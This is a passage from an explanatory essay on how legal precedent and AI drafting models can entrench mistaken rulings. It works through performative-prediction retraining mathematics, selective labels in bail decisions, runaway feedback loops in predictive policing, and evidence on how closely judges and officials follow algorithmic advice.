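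To see how much the choice matters, suppose cases differ only in how many days a claimant waited before explaining a missed review. The high court would excuse up to four days, but so far it has ruled on only one case, refusing an appeal after nine days, so the lower court refuses everyone. A claimants' charity takes a four-day case to the high court and wins. The lower court follows whichever ruling is nearer, so it now excuses any delay under six and a half days, more than the high court would allow. Another claimant then brings a five-day case and loses. The limit falls to four and a half days, and no later case can raise it, because the high court will never excuse a delay of more than four.

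Dutz and colleagues find the same kind of permanent damage when a litigant picks the case that looks best at the time without planning ahead. They also find that losing a case can help a litigant. Imagine a lower court that grants every claim and an insurer that wants it to refuse all but one small class of claims. The high court would do the opposite of what the insurer wants and refuse only that class. If the insurer supports a claim from that class, it loses, because the high court rejects the claim. But the lower court's only precedent is now a refusal, so it refuses everything, which is close to what the insurer wanted.

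The high court in the model discards past rulings only when it decides a new case and finds that no permitted rule fits all the rulings together. Even then it discards as few as possible, so other rulings that it would now reject remain in the record. In a version where each case has *d* measurable features and the lower court draws a straight boundary between wins and losses, a litigant can teach the lower court any achievable rule with two cases, provided the high court still agrees with the whole record. If the record contains outdated rulings, the litigant may need as many as 2*d* + 1 cases, which is 21 for cases with ten features.

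The paper calls its model highly stylised and warns that we may learn nothing from it about the real US court system. Unlike those in the model, real litigants do not know a high court's rule in advance, and real lower courts read reasons. An AI model trained to predict who will win resembles the theory's lower court more than a judge does, because it learns from facts and results. For such a system, the order of the cases may matter less than which cases are missing.

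### Two centuries of US opinions

These theories suggest that law should become harder to redirect as precedents accumulate. In *When Common Law Ages*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 3,976,542 US judicial opinions from 1800 to 2000.

Their measure relies on citations. For each opinion, they sorted later cases into those that cite the opinion but none of the earlier cases it relied on (*a*), those that cite both (*b*), and those that cite only the earlier cases (*c*). The disruption index is then:

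D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that later judges treated the opinion as a new starting point. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation as "separate but equal", scores 0.03 because judges kept citing it together with the earlier cases it relied on. *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended segregation in public schools in 1954, scores 0.33, while most opinions of the time scored around 0.1.

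Court decisions became much less disruptive on average during the nineteenth century, and the decline began to level off in the twentieth. Federal courts briefly reversed the trend in the 1870s, during Reconstruction after the Civil War, which fits the idea that law changes in bursts. US Supreme Court decisions were on average more than three times as disruptive as those of lower federal courts. If a mistake spreads through low-level rulings, the Supreme Court is therefore best placed to break the pattern, but few of those cases will ever reach it.

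The study proposes that the volume of case law is one cause of this inertia. The total number of published cases grew roughly in proportion to the population to the power of 1.74, so a doubling of the population went with about 3.3 times as many cases. This exponent does not directly measure inertia. The count is cumulative, so it would keep rising even if courts published the same number of cases every year.

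Lee and colleagues tested the link between case volume and inertia in a separate statistical analysis, with mixed results. Over the full two centuries, opinions were less disruptive where more cases had accumulated. Between 1937 and 2000, volume no longer had a significant effect once the researchers added measures of the Supreme Court's politics. In that period, opinions were less disruptive when the justices were more ideologically divided. The researchers suggest that lower-court judges become more cautious when they cannot predict how a divided Supreme Court would receive a bold ruling.

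All of these are correlations, and the index is calculated only from citation patterns, so it cannot distinguish a court stuck with a bad rule from one that keeps a good rule on purpose. Part of the early decline may also come from the measure itself. A young legal system has few precedents to cite, and when an opinion cites few earlier cases, later judges have little to cite alongside it, which raises its score. The researchers also found a decline with two alternative versions of the index, but they accept that concerns about statistical artefacts remain. The data stop in 2000, so they could serve as a pre-AI baseline for later decades.

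### When the law corrects itself

In 1977 the economist Paul Rubin and the legal scholar George Priest each argued that harmful rules tend to disappear because they attract more litigation than good ones. The people harmed by a rule have more to gain from challenging it, so courts get more chances to replace it, and the law can improve even if judges are not trying to improve it.

Suppose that each year a harmful rule has a 40% chance of being challenged and a good rule has a 10% chance, and that the court decides every challenge by tossing a coin. The harmful rule then has a 20% chance of being overturned each year, and the good rule has a 5% chance. Over the long run, the good rule is in force 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, of the time.

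Precedent slows the process. If courts keep the existing rule in nine challenges out of ten, whichever rule it is, the long-run figure remains 80%, but a harmful rule lasts 25 years on average instead of five. A defender of the theory can argue that the law still reaches the same long-run result, though a critic can reply that 25 years is most of a claimant's working life.

The theory also depends heavily on who goes to court. Suppose a harsh rule mainly hurts poor claimants, who have only a 10% chance of challenging it each year, while the agency has a 40% chance of challenging a fair rule. The result is then reversed, and the fair rule is in force only 20% of the time. AI could help these claimants. The Stanford researchers found that people without lawyers in California were filing more AI-drafted complaints, which may mean that more people can afford to challenge a bad rule, if courts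 have time to read what they file.

The economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer examine the hopeful view in *The Evolution of Precedent*. In their model, judges have personal biases and find it burdensome to change a precedent, and they can either overrule earlier decisions or distinguish them. The law reaches fully efficient rules only under very special circumstances, but under more plausible conditions the evolution of precedent is still beneficial on average. This claim is more modest than Priest's and Rubin's, and it is compatible with some bad rules lasting a long time.

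Todd Zywicki's *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* attributes the common law's early tendency towards efficient rules to weak precedent, a legal order with many separate centres of authority, and reliance on contracts and custom. As these conditions changed, in Zywicki's view, the tendency declined and interest groups became more able to shape the law to their advantage. If Zywicki is right, using a single drafting model in every office of an agency would reduce the variety from which better rules could emerge. Several competing models might do less harm, but only if they gave different answers.

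Self-correction also requires somebody to notice the problem. Gillette (2000), in *The Path Dependence of the Law*, observes that precedent may discourage judges from detecting changed conditions, because they don't have to justify a decision again unless they see something new in the case. Whether they rely on precedent too much or too little then depends on how easily they can tell a bad precedent from a good one. Using AI to draft rulings could weaken that ability if Liu Zhuang is right that judges test their first view by writing out the reasons.

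## What retraining does when the model shaped the data

Old decisions can persist through retraining as well as through precedent, because each new version of a drafting model learns partly from its predecessor's output. Researchers in performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that dates from 2020, have worked out when such a process corrects itself, how quickly, and where it ends up. Their theorems describe simplified systems and have not been tested on court records, but they identify the quantities that determine whether an old mistake fades.

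### Predictions that change what they predict

Performativity is the effect of a deployed prediction on the outcomes it predicts. This effect can prevent the predicted outcome or help bring it about, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

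Models that draft rulings mostly work in the second, self-fulfilling way, because the outcome they predict is the decision itself. An officer who signs a draft refusal makes the prediction come true. A bank that lends to a doubtful customer eventually finds out whether the customer repays, but Joan Marlow's agency will not learn from any later event whether she had good cause for missing her review.

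Researchers describe the effect with a distribution map, D(θ), where θ stands for the model's internal numbers and D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. For Marlow's agency, D(θ) would cover which appeals arrive, which succeed and what the rulings say. Ordinary machine learning assumes the data would be the same whichever model the agency used.

The formal version of retraining is repeated risk minimisation. The developer deploys the current model θₜ, collects the data that result, and picks the model that fits those data best:

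θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss ℓ(*z*; θ), for data *z* drawn from D(θₜ)

The loss ℓ is a penalty for poor fit, such as the squared difference between the predicted and the actual result.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss, with each model judged on the data it would itself produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why stability is much easier to check. A developer can retrain once and see whether the model changes. To check optimality, the developer would have to know how people would respond to every model it might have deployed instead.

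### When retraining settles down

The field's founding theorem, which Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt proved in 2020, gives conditions under which retraining converges. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, restate it using three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
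- The smoothness, β, limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss.
- The curvature, γ, measures how steeply the loss rises as a model moves away from the best fit. When curvature is low, many models fit almost equally well, and a slight change in the data can move the best one a long way.

Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ρ = εβ/γ < 1

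Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most ρ. If ρ is below 1, repeated retraining makes the candidates converge to the same model.

Suppose a model has only one parameter, the share of appeals it grants, and officers follow it in 80% of cases. Raising the model's rate by ten points raises the rate in the signed rulings by eight points, so ε is 0.8. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so ρ is also 0.8 and retraining converges.

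Retraining may not converge if people's responses to the model change abruptly. Suppose managers order officers to refuse every appeal whenever the model grants more than half, and to allow every appeal whenever it grants half or less. A model that grants everything then produces a year of refusals. The next version learns to refuse everything, which produces a year of grants, and the cycle continues because no stable model exists. The managers are invented, but the mathematics comes from an example in the 2020 paper, and real institutions also act on cut-offs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, where students' chances of graduating jump at the predicted risk level that triggers extra help.

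Strong influence can make a stable model hard to find even without jumps. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even one is PPAD-hard once ρ is slightly above 1. This makes the problem as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone) in games generally, and researchers do not expect a method that is fast in every case.

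Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the developer mix models. Their method needs a "no-regret" training procedure, whose average loss over many rounds ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The agency keeps every version the procedure has produced and picks one at random for each case. They prove that this mixture becomes stable however people respond to it, meaning that no single model would have fitted the resulting rulings better.

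Retraining on all past data, rather than only the latest round, is one such procedure if the loss has enough curvature. In the example of the see-sawing managers, if the first model grants nothing, this retraining produces grant rates of 100%, 50%, 67%, 50% and 60%, and the swings keep shrinking. A version of the guarantee also covers data that depend on every earlier model, which suits law because rulings influenced by old versions stay in the corpus.

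The method in the September paper reduces the number of models a developer has to deploy along the way. For a model with *d* internal numbers, the number of deployments is roughly *d* times the logarithm of the desired precision, so each tenfold gain in precision adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total. Farina and Perdomo also show that when ρ is at most 1, the developer can average a mixture of this kind into one stable model.

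An agency would struggle to use either result directly. The algorithms require a convex loss, but a drafting model has billions of internal numbers, and its loss is not convex in them (it can have many separate low points). Picking versions at random could also give two claimants with identical files opposite drafts, which conflicts with the aim of treating like cases alike. The results are more useful for explaining why ordinary retraining often stabilizes.

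### Stable but wrong

A model can settle down under retraining and still produce poor decisions. Suppose the agency's model uses too little detail to distinguish between sick-child appeals, so it drafts the same result for all of them. Competent officers working alone would allow 60% of these appeals. With the model, they follow the draft in 80% of cases and decide the other 20% themselves.

If the model always drafts a refusal, the only appeals that succeed are 60% of that last fifth, or 12% of the total. A developer who retrains on these rulings finds that always refusing matches 88% of them and keeps the model, although competent officers working alone would refuse only 40% of these appeals. If the first model had always drafted a grant, 92% of appeals would have succeeded, and the developer would have kept that model instead. Retraining preserves either model, so the agency ends up with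 whichever came first.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one available. In a simple version of its example, the model is a single number θ, the data respond as *z* = 0.8θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θ*z*, where lower is better. A developer who starts at θ = 1 sees data of 0.8 and a loss of −0.30. Moving to θ = 0.8 would cut the loss on those data to −0.32, so the developer retrains. But the data then move to 0.64, and the loss rises to −0.19. Each later update also lowers the loss on the latest data but raises it once the data respond, as θ approaches zero, the stable point, where the deployed model's loss is at its maximum. Here ρ is 0.8, so the 2020 theorem applies and guarantees that retraining converges to that point.

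Aiming for performative optimality instead has a drawback, which *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows with an example. Each prediction is a probability, and the outcome follows it almost exactly, except that the true chance is always one percentage point closer to 50%. A predictor that hovers around 50% for everybody is stable and, for practical purposes, perfectly calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a 50% chance happen half the time. It also has the largest possible squared error, about 0.25, because it gives no information about who will win. The error falls to 0.01 if the predictor gives everyone 0% or everyone 100%, because the prediction itself then makes nearly everyone lose or nearly everyone win.

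By this measure, an agency whose officers followed its model that closely would do equally well whether it refused or granted every appeal. Stability and optimality both describe how well a model fits the data it helped to create. Judging whether the rulings are right requires a standard from outside the loop, such as the unassisted standard.

### How fast a gap closes

Such a standard makes it possible to calculate the speed of correction. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a language model that developers repeatedly train on a mixture of fresh data and its own output. The usual training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so if training works perfectly, each new model reproduces the mixture.

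For rulings, let the influence share, λ, be the fraction of each round's decisions that simply follow the model. The rest, 1 − λ, is the fresh human share, which follows the unassisted standard *P\**. If the model's current grant rate is *P*ₜ, then the next one is

*P*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)*P\** + λ*P*ₜ

Subtracting *P\** from both sides gives

*P*ₜ₊₁ − *P\** = λ(*P*ₜ − *P\**)

Each round therefore multiplies the gap from the unassisted standard by λ, so after *t* rounds the gap is λᵗ times its original size.

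Suppose the standard has changed so that 60% of appeals should now be granted, perhaps because clinics no longer hand out notes, but the model still grants 40%. At λ = 0.8, officers decide a fifth of appeals afresh, granting 60% of them, and follow the model in the rest, granting 40%. The overall rate is 44%, so the next model grants 44%. The one after that grants 47.2%, and the tenth grants 57.9%, which is 2.1 points short of 60%. At λ = 0.95, the tenth model is still 12 points short.

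The gap halves in about three rounds at λ = 0.8, 13.5 rounds at 0.95 and 69 rounds at 0.99. If the agency retrains once a year, 69 rounds is a human lifetime. Small differences in λ matter most near 1, where they are also hardest to notice, because an officer who overrides one draft in twenty and an officer who overrides one in a hundred both appear to agree nearly always.

An average λ can also mislead. Hardt shows that when influence varies between kinds of case, each kind converges at its own speed. If half the appeals are unusual ones with λ = 0.65 and half are routine ones with λ = 0.95, the average λ is still 0.8, but after ten rounds the gap is 0.3 points for the unusual appeals and 12 for the routine ones. The average gap is then about 6 points, nearly three times what it would be if every appeal had λ = 0.8.

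The calculation assumes that the model reproduces the proportions of results in its training data. A model that always drafts the more common result behaves like the all-or-nothing model above and can stay wrong indefinitely at the same λ. The calculation also assumes that nothing else affects the rate, since a small bias added at each retraining would change the endpoint. Finally, it assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data. If claimants without a doctor's note stop appealing, there will be no new decisions about them, and their gap will not shrink.

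### Keeping every ruling

So far the developer has trained each version only on the latest round of rulings. But old decisions remain part of the law, and most developers also keep old data, so Hardt works out a second case in which each round's data is added to all the earlier data.

In this example, an archive starts with 1,000 rulings, of which 400 are grants, and gains 1,000 new rulings each round, with λ = 0.8. In the first round, 800 of the new rulings follow the model and include 320 grants. The other 200 are fresh rulings and include 120 grants, a rate of 60%. The pool now holds 840 grants in 2,000 rulings, or 42%, so its gap from the fresh rate has fallen only from 20 points to 18. Training on the new rulings alone would have cut the gap to 16 points.

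The 800 rulings that follow the model leave the pool's average unchanged, because the model already matches that average. Only the 200 fresh rulings in each round move it, and they join a pool of 2,000, then 3,000, then 4,000. In general, if each round adds *r* fresh rulings and brings the pool to size *N*, the gap is multiplied by 1 − *r*/*N*, which gets closer to 1 each round.

The table gives the number of points that remain, out of 20, after ten rounds.

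| Training data | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 0 | 2.1 | 12.0 |
| All rulings, with a starting archive equal to one round | 1.8 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| All rulings, with a starting archive equal to ten rounds | 10.0 | 17.5 | 19.3 |

The λ = 0 column shows the effect of the archive alone, without AI influence. Even then, a model trained on all the rulings would be off by 10 points after ten rounds if it started with ten rounds of old rulings, because any statistical summary of a long record lags behind the present. AI influence makes the lag much worse because most new rulings then follow the model, so they do less to dilute the old ones.

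When the model trains only on the latest data, the gap shrinks by the same factor each round. Hardt shows that with a growing pool, the gap instead shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds raised to a negative power whose size equals the fresh share. For a share of 0.2, each further halving takes about 32 times as many rounds as the one before. With the small archive, the gap takes 45 rounds to halve and would take about 100,000 to reach the 2.1 points that training on only the latest data reaches in ten.

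If the agency decides 1,000 appeals a round, training on the latest data at λ = 0.8 leads to about 710 more refusals over ten rounds than unassisted officers would have issued. Training on all the data, with the large archive, leads to about 1,500 more.

Keeping all past rulings in the training data also has advantages. It steadied the agency with the see-sawing managers, which would otherwise have swung between refusing and granting every appeal. It also limits the damage from one bad round. If a mistaken instruction makes officers refuse every appeal for a year, a model trained only on that year learns to refuse every appeal, while a model also trained on the ten years before it moves only an eleventh of the way there. But older rulings preserve outdated standards as well as sound ones, and the model cannot distinguish between them.

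Courts can avoid this problem by overruling earlier decisions, but a model that learns from how often something appears in its training text has no such mechanism unless its developer adds one.

### When the standard keeps moving

Real standards rarely change once and then stay fixed. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data with two parts, one that responds to the model and one that changes for outside reasons. The independent part makes convergence easier. If half the data are independent of the model, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity that the 2020 theorem allows. Its performance then depends on how far the target moves in total. Retraining on recent data works well when the target changes slowly, but badly when it changes erratically.

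Suppose the unassisted standard in the grant-rate example rises by one point every round. A model trained on the latest data eventually lags the standard by a constant amount, equal to one point divided by the fresh share. That is 5 points at λ = 0.8 and 20 points at λ = 0.95. A model trained on all past rulings keeps falling further behind. Its lag eventually grows by 0.83 points a round at λ = 0.8, and would grow by half a point a round even with no AI influence.

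Social attitudes can take decades to shift and might move the standard by much less than a point a year. The lag at λ = 0.8 would then be too small to matter. But a change such as the move to video consultations could take only a year or two.

### A shrinking fresh share

The influence share, λ, can also change. An agency that sees officers accept nearly every draft may conclude that the model is reliable and give officers less time to check its drafts, which raises λ. But officers accept more drafts whenever λ rises, whether or not the drafts have improved.

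At λ = 1, each new model reproduces the previous one exactly, so a grant rate of 40% is stable, as 10% or 90% would be. The developer would see that retraining leaves the model unchanged, but could not tell from this whether the model's rulings were right.

Whether the gap closes as λ approaches 1 depends on how quickly λ rises. Hardt proves that, as long as no round is wholly independent of the model, the gap closes completely if and only if the fresh shares of all the rounds add up to infinity. If the fresh share starts at 20% and halves every round, to 10%, then 5%, and so on, the shares add up to only 40% and the gap never falls below 13 points. If the share falls more slowly, to a half, a third, then a quarter of its starting value, and so on, the sum grows without limit and the gap eventually closes, but after ten rounds it is still 10.8 points.

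The pool of old rulings works similarly. Even if the agency decides a constant fifth of its new appeals afresh, each new batch of those decisions makes up a smaller fraction of everything the model learns from. The fraction falls slowly enough that its sum over successive retrainings grows without limit, so correction is theoretically certain but very slow.

For the same reason, a small fresh share helps more in the long run if it is permanent than a large one that shrinks every year. An agency that permanently reserved 5% of its appeals for officers working without the model would eventually close the gap. An agency that started at 20% and halved the share each year would not, although it would be ahead for the first eight years.

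### Does law supply an independent signal?

Hardt's optimistic conclusion is that retraining finds whatever part of the outcome does not depend on the model, even if that part is small. He calls this the stable signal principle. If a click on a platform depends 90% on the display ranking and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining eventually settles on quality. Contrary to a common fear, the model's influence does not have to overwhelm everything else.

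The more general form of the result gives a weaker guarantee, however. The outcome equals *a* times the independent signal plus *b* times the model's prediction, and *a* and *b* need not add up to 1. If *b* is between 0 and 1, retraining converges to *a*/(1 − *b*) times the signal. Suppose officers decide 20% of appeals themselves and follow the model in 70%, while a faulty filter automatically refuses the remaining 10%. The grant rate then settles at 40%, two-thirds of the proper 60%. If *b* is 1 or more, retraining converges only with an added penalty on large predictions or a rescaling after each round.

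In all these versions the ranking stays the same, but the level may change. This is less of a problem for a video platform, which mainly needs the ranking, than for a claimant like Marlow. Her payment depends on which side of the line her appeal falls, even if weaker appeals rank below hers.

A harder problem for law is that the independent signal may not exist. A video's quality doesn't change when a platform ranks it badly, but the unassisted standard enters the record only through people who decide cases without following the model. Those people learn their trade partly from past rulings, and new officers in Marlow's agency may never have read a ruling on missed reviews that the model did not influence. Precedent can also oblige a judge who never uses AI to follow an AI-assisted ruling, so the fresh share may be much smaller than the share of rulings written without AI.

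In an extended version of the recursion, λ stays at 0.8, but the officers who decide afresh move their own standard a tenth of the way towards the model's grant rate each round. The officers start at 60% and the model at 40%. After ten rounds the officers grant 53.5% and the model grants 53.0%. The model is still 7 points below the 60% that competent people would grant if it had never existed, but an auditor who compared it with the officers would find a gap of half a point and conclude that it had almost caught up. Both rates settle at 53.3%, and further retraining doesn't move them. The measured gap closes faster than in the original example because the officers are also moving towards the model.

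The tenth is an assumption, and no court has published a value for it or for λ. AI drafting was rare in the December 2025 survey of US federal judges, which suggests that λ was low in those courts. In Shenzhen, λ may be low for results, which the judge reaches first, and high for the reasons, which the system then drafts.

Courts also have sources of judgement that do not depend on the model. Legislatures change statutes, lawyers have clients who pay them to attack the usual reasoning, and appeal judges can hear a question without seeing the agency's draft. Suppose an appeal court rejects the written-record rule, and for one round every officer decides missed-review appeals on the court's reasoning alone, so λ is zero for that round. If the developer trains the next model only on those rulings, the whole gap closes at once. If the developer adds them to an archive of ten earlier rounds, the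 gap falls from 20 points to 18.2.

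## How errors become entrenched

An appeal court can fully correct a mistake in one decision, but only if somebody has noticed it and paid to challenge it. Many mistakes are never appealed. A decision can prevent the events that would have shown it was wrong. An official's signature can make a model's mistake look like independent human judgement, and an invented case can gain credibility because a judge has cited it. Most of the evidence on the first two problems comes from bail and policing, where outcomes are easier to count than in written rulings. The third problem has already occurred in real judgments.

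### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge who sets bail has to predict whether a defendant, if released, will return to court and not commit a crime. The court can check that prediction only if the judge releases the defendant, because a detained defendant has no chance to show that release would have been safe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since a model learns from recorded outcomes ("labels") and the court has these only for defendants whom judges released.

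Researchers can't fill the gap by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people of the same age with the same charges and record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain why in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts. Judges also react to things the data leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, so the two groups may differ in unrecorded ways.

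Suppose 100 defendants look identical in a court's database, which does not include addresses. Judges release the 60 who live locally and detain the 40 who live in another state.

| | Local address | Out-of-state address |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 60 | 40 |
| Judges' decision | release | detain |
| Would miss court if released, supposing the judges are right about addresses | 6 | 16 |
| Would miss court if released, supposing the judges are wrong | 6 | 4 |
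| Missed court dates in the record | 6 | none |

The last row is the same whether the judges are right or wrong. If they are wrong, out-of-state defendants are just as reliable as local ones, and the court is jailing 36 people who would have turned up. A model trained to imitate the judges would learn to detain out-of-state defendants once the data included addresses. A model trained on outcomes would predict that 10% of all these defendants, local and out-of-state, would miss court, but if the judges are right, the true figure is 22%.

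The address is a realistic choice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Angelova and co-authors examined 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were significantly more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although the address did not predict misconduct particularly well.

Disagreement between judges can recover some of the missing evidence. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors (2018) used bail cases that a court had assigned at random to judges of differing leniency. In the example, suppose a more lenient judge receives 100 similar defendants and releases 80, including 20 from out of state. If eight of the 80 miss court, the extra releases added only two failures, and the stricter judges were wrong about addresses. If 14 miss court, the stricter judges were right. The comparison still provides no evidence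 about the 20 people whom even the lenient judge detains. For such defendants, Kleinberg and co-authors had to try several assumptions. Their simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

This method needs judges who decide similar cases differently, which is unfair to the people before the court but makes its decisions easier to learn from. If every judge in a court followed the same model, there would be no lenient judge, and so no evidence from that judge's releases.

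### Runaway loops in predictive policing

A bad bail rule leaves gaps in the data, and a model can also widen such gaps by determining where the next data come from. Predictive policing software uses crime records to direct patrols, which then create new records in the places they visit. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this in 2016 with drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and found that the software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign and four co-authors, explains the result mathematically.

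Their model treats the crime record as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day the police department draws a ball at random, sends a patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

Suppose North and South have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with six balls for North and four for South. Every discovery makes another patrol to the same district more likely. The districts' shares of patrols eventually settle, because one new ball hardly matters among thousands, but where they settle depends on early luck. North's long-run share averages 60%, the same as its starting share, even though the crime rates are equal. In about a quarter of runs, South ends up with more patrols than North.

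The result is more extreme if the rates differ. If patrols discover a crime on 20% of visits to North and 10% of visits to South, a department that divided its patrols in proportion to crime would send two-thirds of them to North. In the urn model, North's share instead rises towards 100%. Leaving chance aside, North has about 94% of patrols by the time it has 600 records.

How fast this happens depends heavily on how much the districts' crime rates differ. If the rates are 11% and 10%, North's share still tends to 100% in theory, but after 600 records it has reached only about 70%. A real department would probably change its software, its boundaries or its chief long before the share neared 100%, but by then it would already be sending North far more than the 52% of patrols that North's crime rate justifies.

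Ensign and co-authors proposed a correction that changes which discoveries enter the urn. After a patrol finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. If North has 90% of the balls, the department adds a ball for one in ten of the crimes it finds there and nine in ten of those it finds in South. Patrols visit North nine times as often, so the two effects cancel, and the record grows in proportion to the real crime rates. With rates of 20% and 10%, the patrols settle at two-thirds and one-third.

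The correction works because the department knows how likely it was to visit each district. Joan Marlow's agency doesn't know how likely a claimant without a doctor's note was to appeal, or to mention the neighbour who could have confirmed the story. If the chance has fallen to zero, reweighting can't help because there are no cases to reweight.

Outside reports are another source of evidence. Residents report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby, and Ensign and co-authors found that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it without the correction. These reports also have gaps. In 2021 Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova used survey data from Bogotá, Colombia, to simulate a system that learned only from victims' reports. The system moved predicted hot spots away from high-crime districts where victims seldom went to the police. Appeals have a similar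 gap, because an agency hears mostly from claimants who expect to be believed.

Field evidence for runaway policing is weaker than the theoretical case. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when an algorithm chose patrol areas and days when human analysts did. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded the company that sold the software. The analysts also worked from police records, so they and the algorithm may have missed the same crimes.

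### How closely people follow the model

Human review should supply the evidence that the feedback loop lacks, but it would add little if officials had a strong automation bias. This is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice when other information should also count. On the whole, though, experiments with judges have found either that they rely too little on such advice or that they show neither problem.

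The best evidence is the first randomised field trial of risk scores with judges, which Imai and co-authors (2023) and Ben-Michael and co-authors (2025) analysed. In some of the trial's 1,891 cases, judges received recommendations based on the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score that predicts misconduct before trial. In the others, they decided without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. But they made mistakes about as often with the score as without it, both in releasing people who reoffended and in restricting people who would not have reoffended.

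The 70% rate at which judges followed the advice overstates the influence share, λ, because they would often have made the same decision anyway. Suppose that, working alone, they would have matched the recommendation in 65% of cases. The advice then changed their decision in 5 of the 35 cases in every hundred where they would have disagreed, so λ is about 0.14. The 65% is invented, but an agency that treats its officers' agreement rate as λ will overstate the model's influence in the same way.

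Other studies also suggest that people often disregard risk scores. In one laboratory experiment, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. In another, people with advice predicted better than people without it but significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so they rejected good advice as well as bad. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that courts' use of risk tools was associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Stevenson and Doleac found that a sentencing tool's influence in Virginia fell over time, contrary to the usual fear that officials will grow lazier and rely on such tools more.

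In the study of 62 judges, a minority made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. They seem to have used information the algorithm lacked, since they were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances.

Officials outside the courts may be no more credulous than judges. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice, even when other information in the file pointed against the advice. But the last experiment took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had wrongly flagged families for childcare benefit fraud, so these civil servants had more reason than usual to be cautious.

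Ujué Agudo and co-authors (2024) provide some evidence on the other side. They asked volunteers to judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice made the volunteers less accurate, particularly if they saw it before forming their own view. This suggests that the Shenzhen courts use the safer order for outcomes, since the judge reaches a preliminary decision before the model drafts the reasons. It also suggests that an officer who starts from a finished refusal, as Marlow's did, runs a greater risk of reaching the wrong outcome.

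None of these trials gave a judge a draft ruling. A judge who gets a risk score still has to read the file and can easily ignore the score, whereas a judge who rejects a draft has to write a new one. Judges can also rely heavily on a recommendation if they trust its source. A 1975 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that judges who said they weighed many factors in setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. The mild effects found for risk scores may therefore understate how much drafts influence judges, though nobody has shown this in a court.

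The trials could also mismeasure influence because judges know they are taking part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) treats a judge's responsiveness to advice as something the experiment can change, for example through which cases get the advice. A judge who sees a score in every case might treat it differently from one who sees it only occasionally, so a trial of one arrangement may produce a wrong estimate of the score's influence under the other.

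### Why a signed mistake looks like human evidence

Even careful reviewers miss some mistakes, and the record doesn't show which decisions are wrong. Suppose Marlow's agency decides 1,000 appeals. In 100 of them, the claimant had good cause but no note, and the model wrongly drafts a refusal. Officers catch 60 of these mistakes and change none of the correct drafts. The archive then contains 40 wrong refusals, perhaps signed by 25 different officers. To a developer who collects them later, they look like the decisions of 25 people who independently read the regulations the same way. The same false appearance of independent agreement lets a legal cascade start from a single model.

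When officers sign drafts that contain mistakes, they also distort the agency's tests of the model. Only 90% of the model's drafts in the 1,000 appeals were right, but officers caught just 60 of the 100 mistakes, so 940 drafts match the signed rulings and a test against the archive gives the model 94%. The score rises as officers catch fewer mistakes, and it would have been 98% if busy officers had caught only 20.

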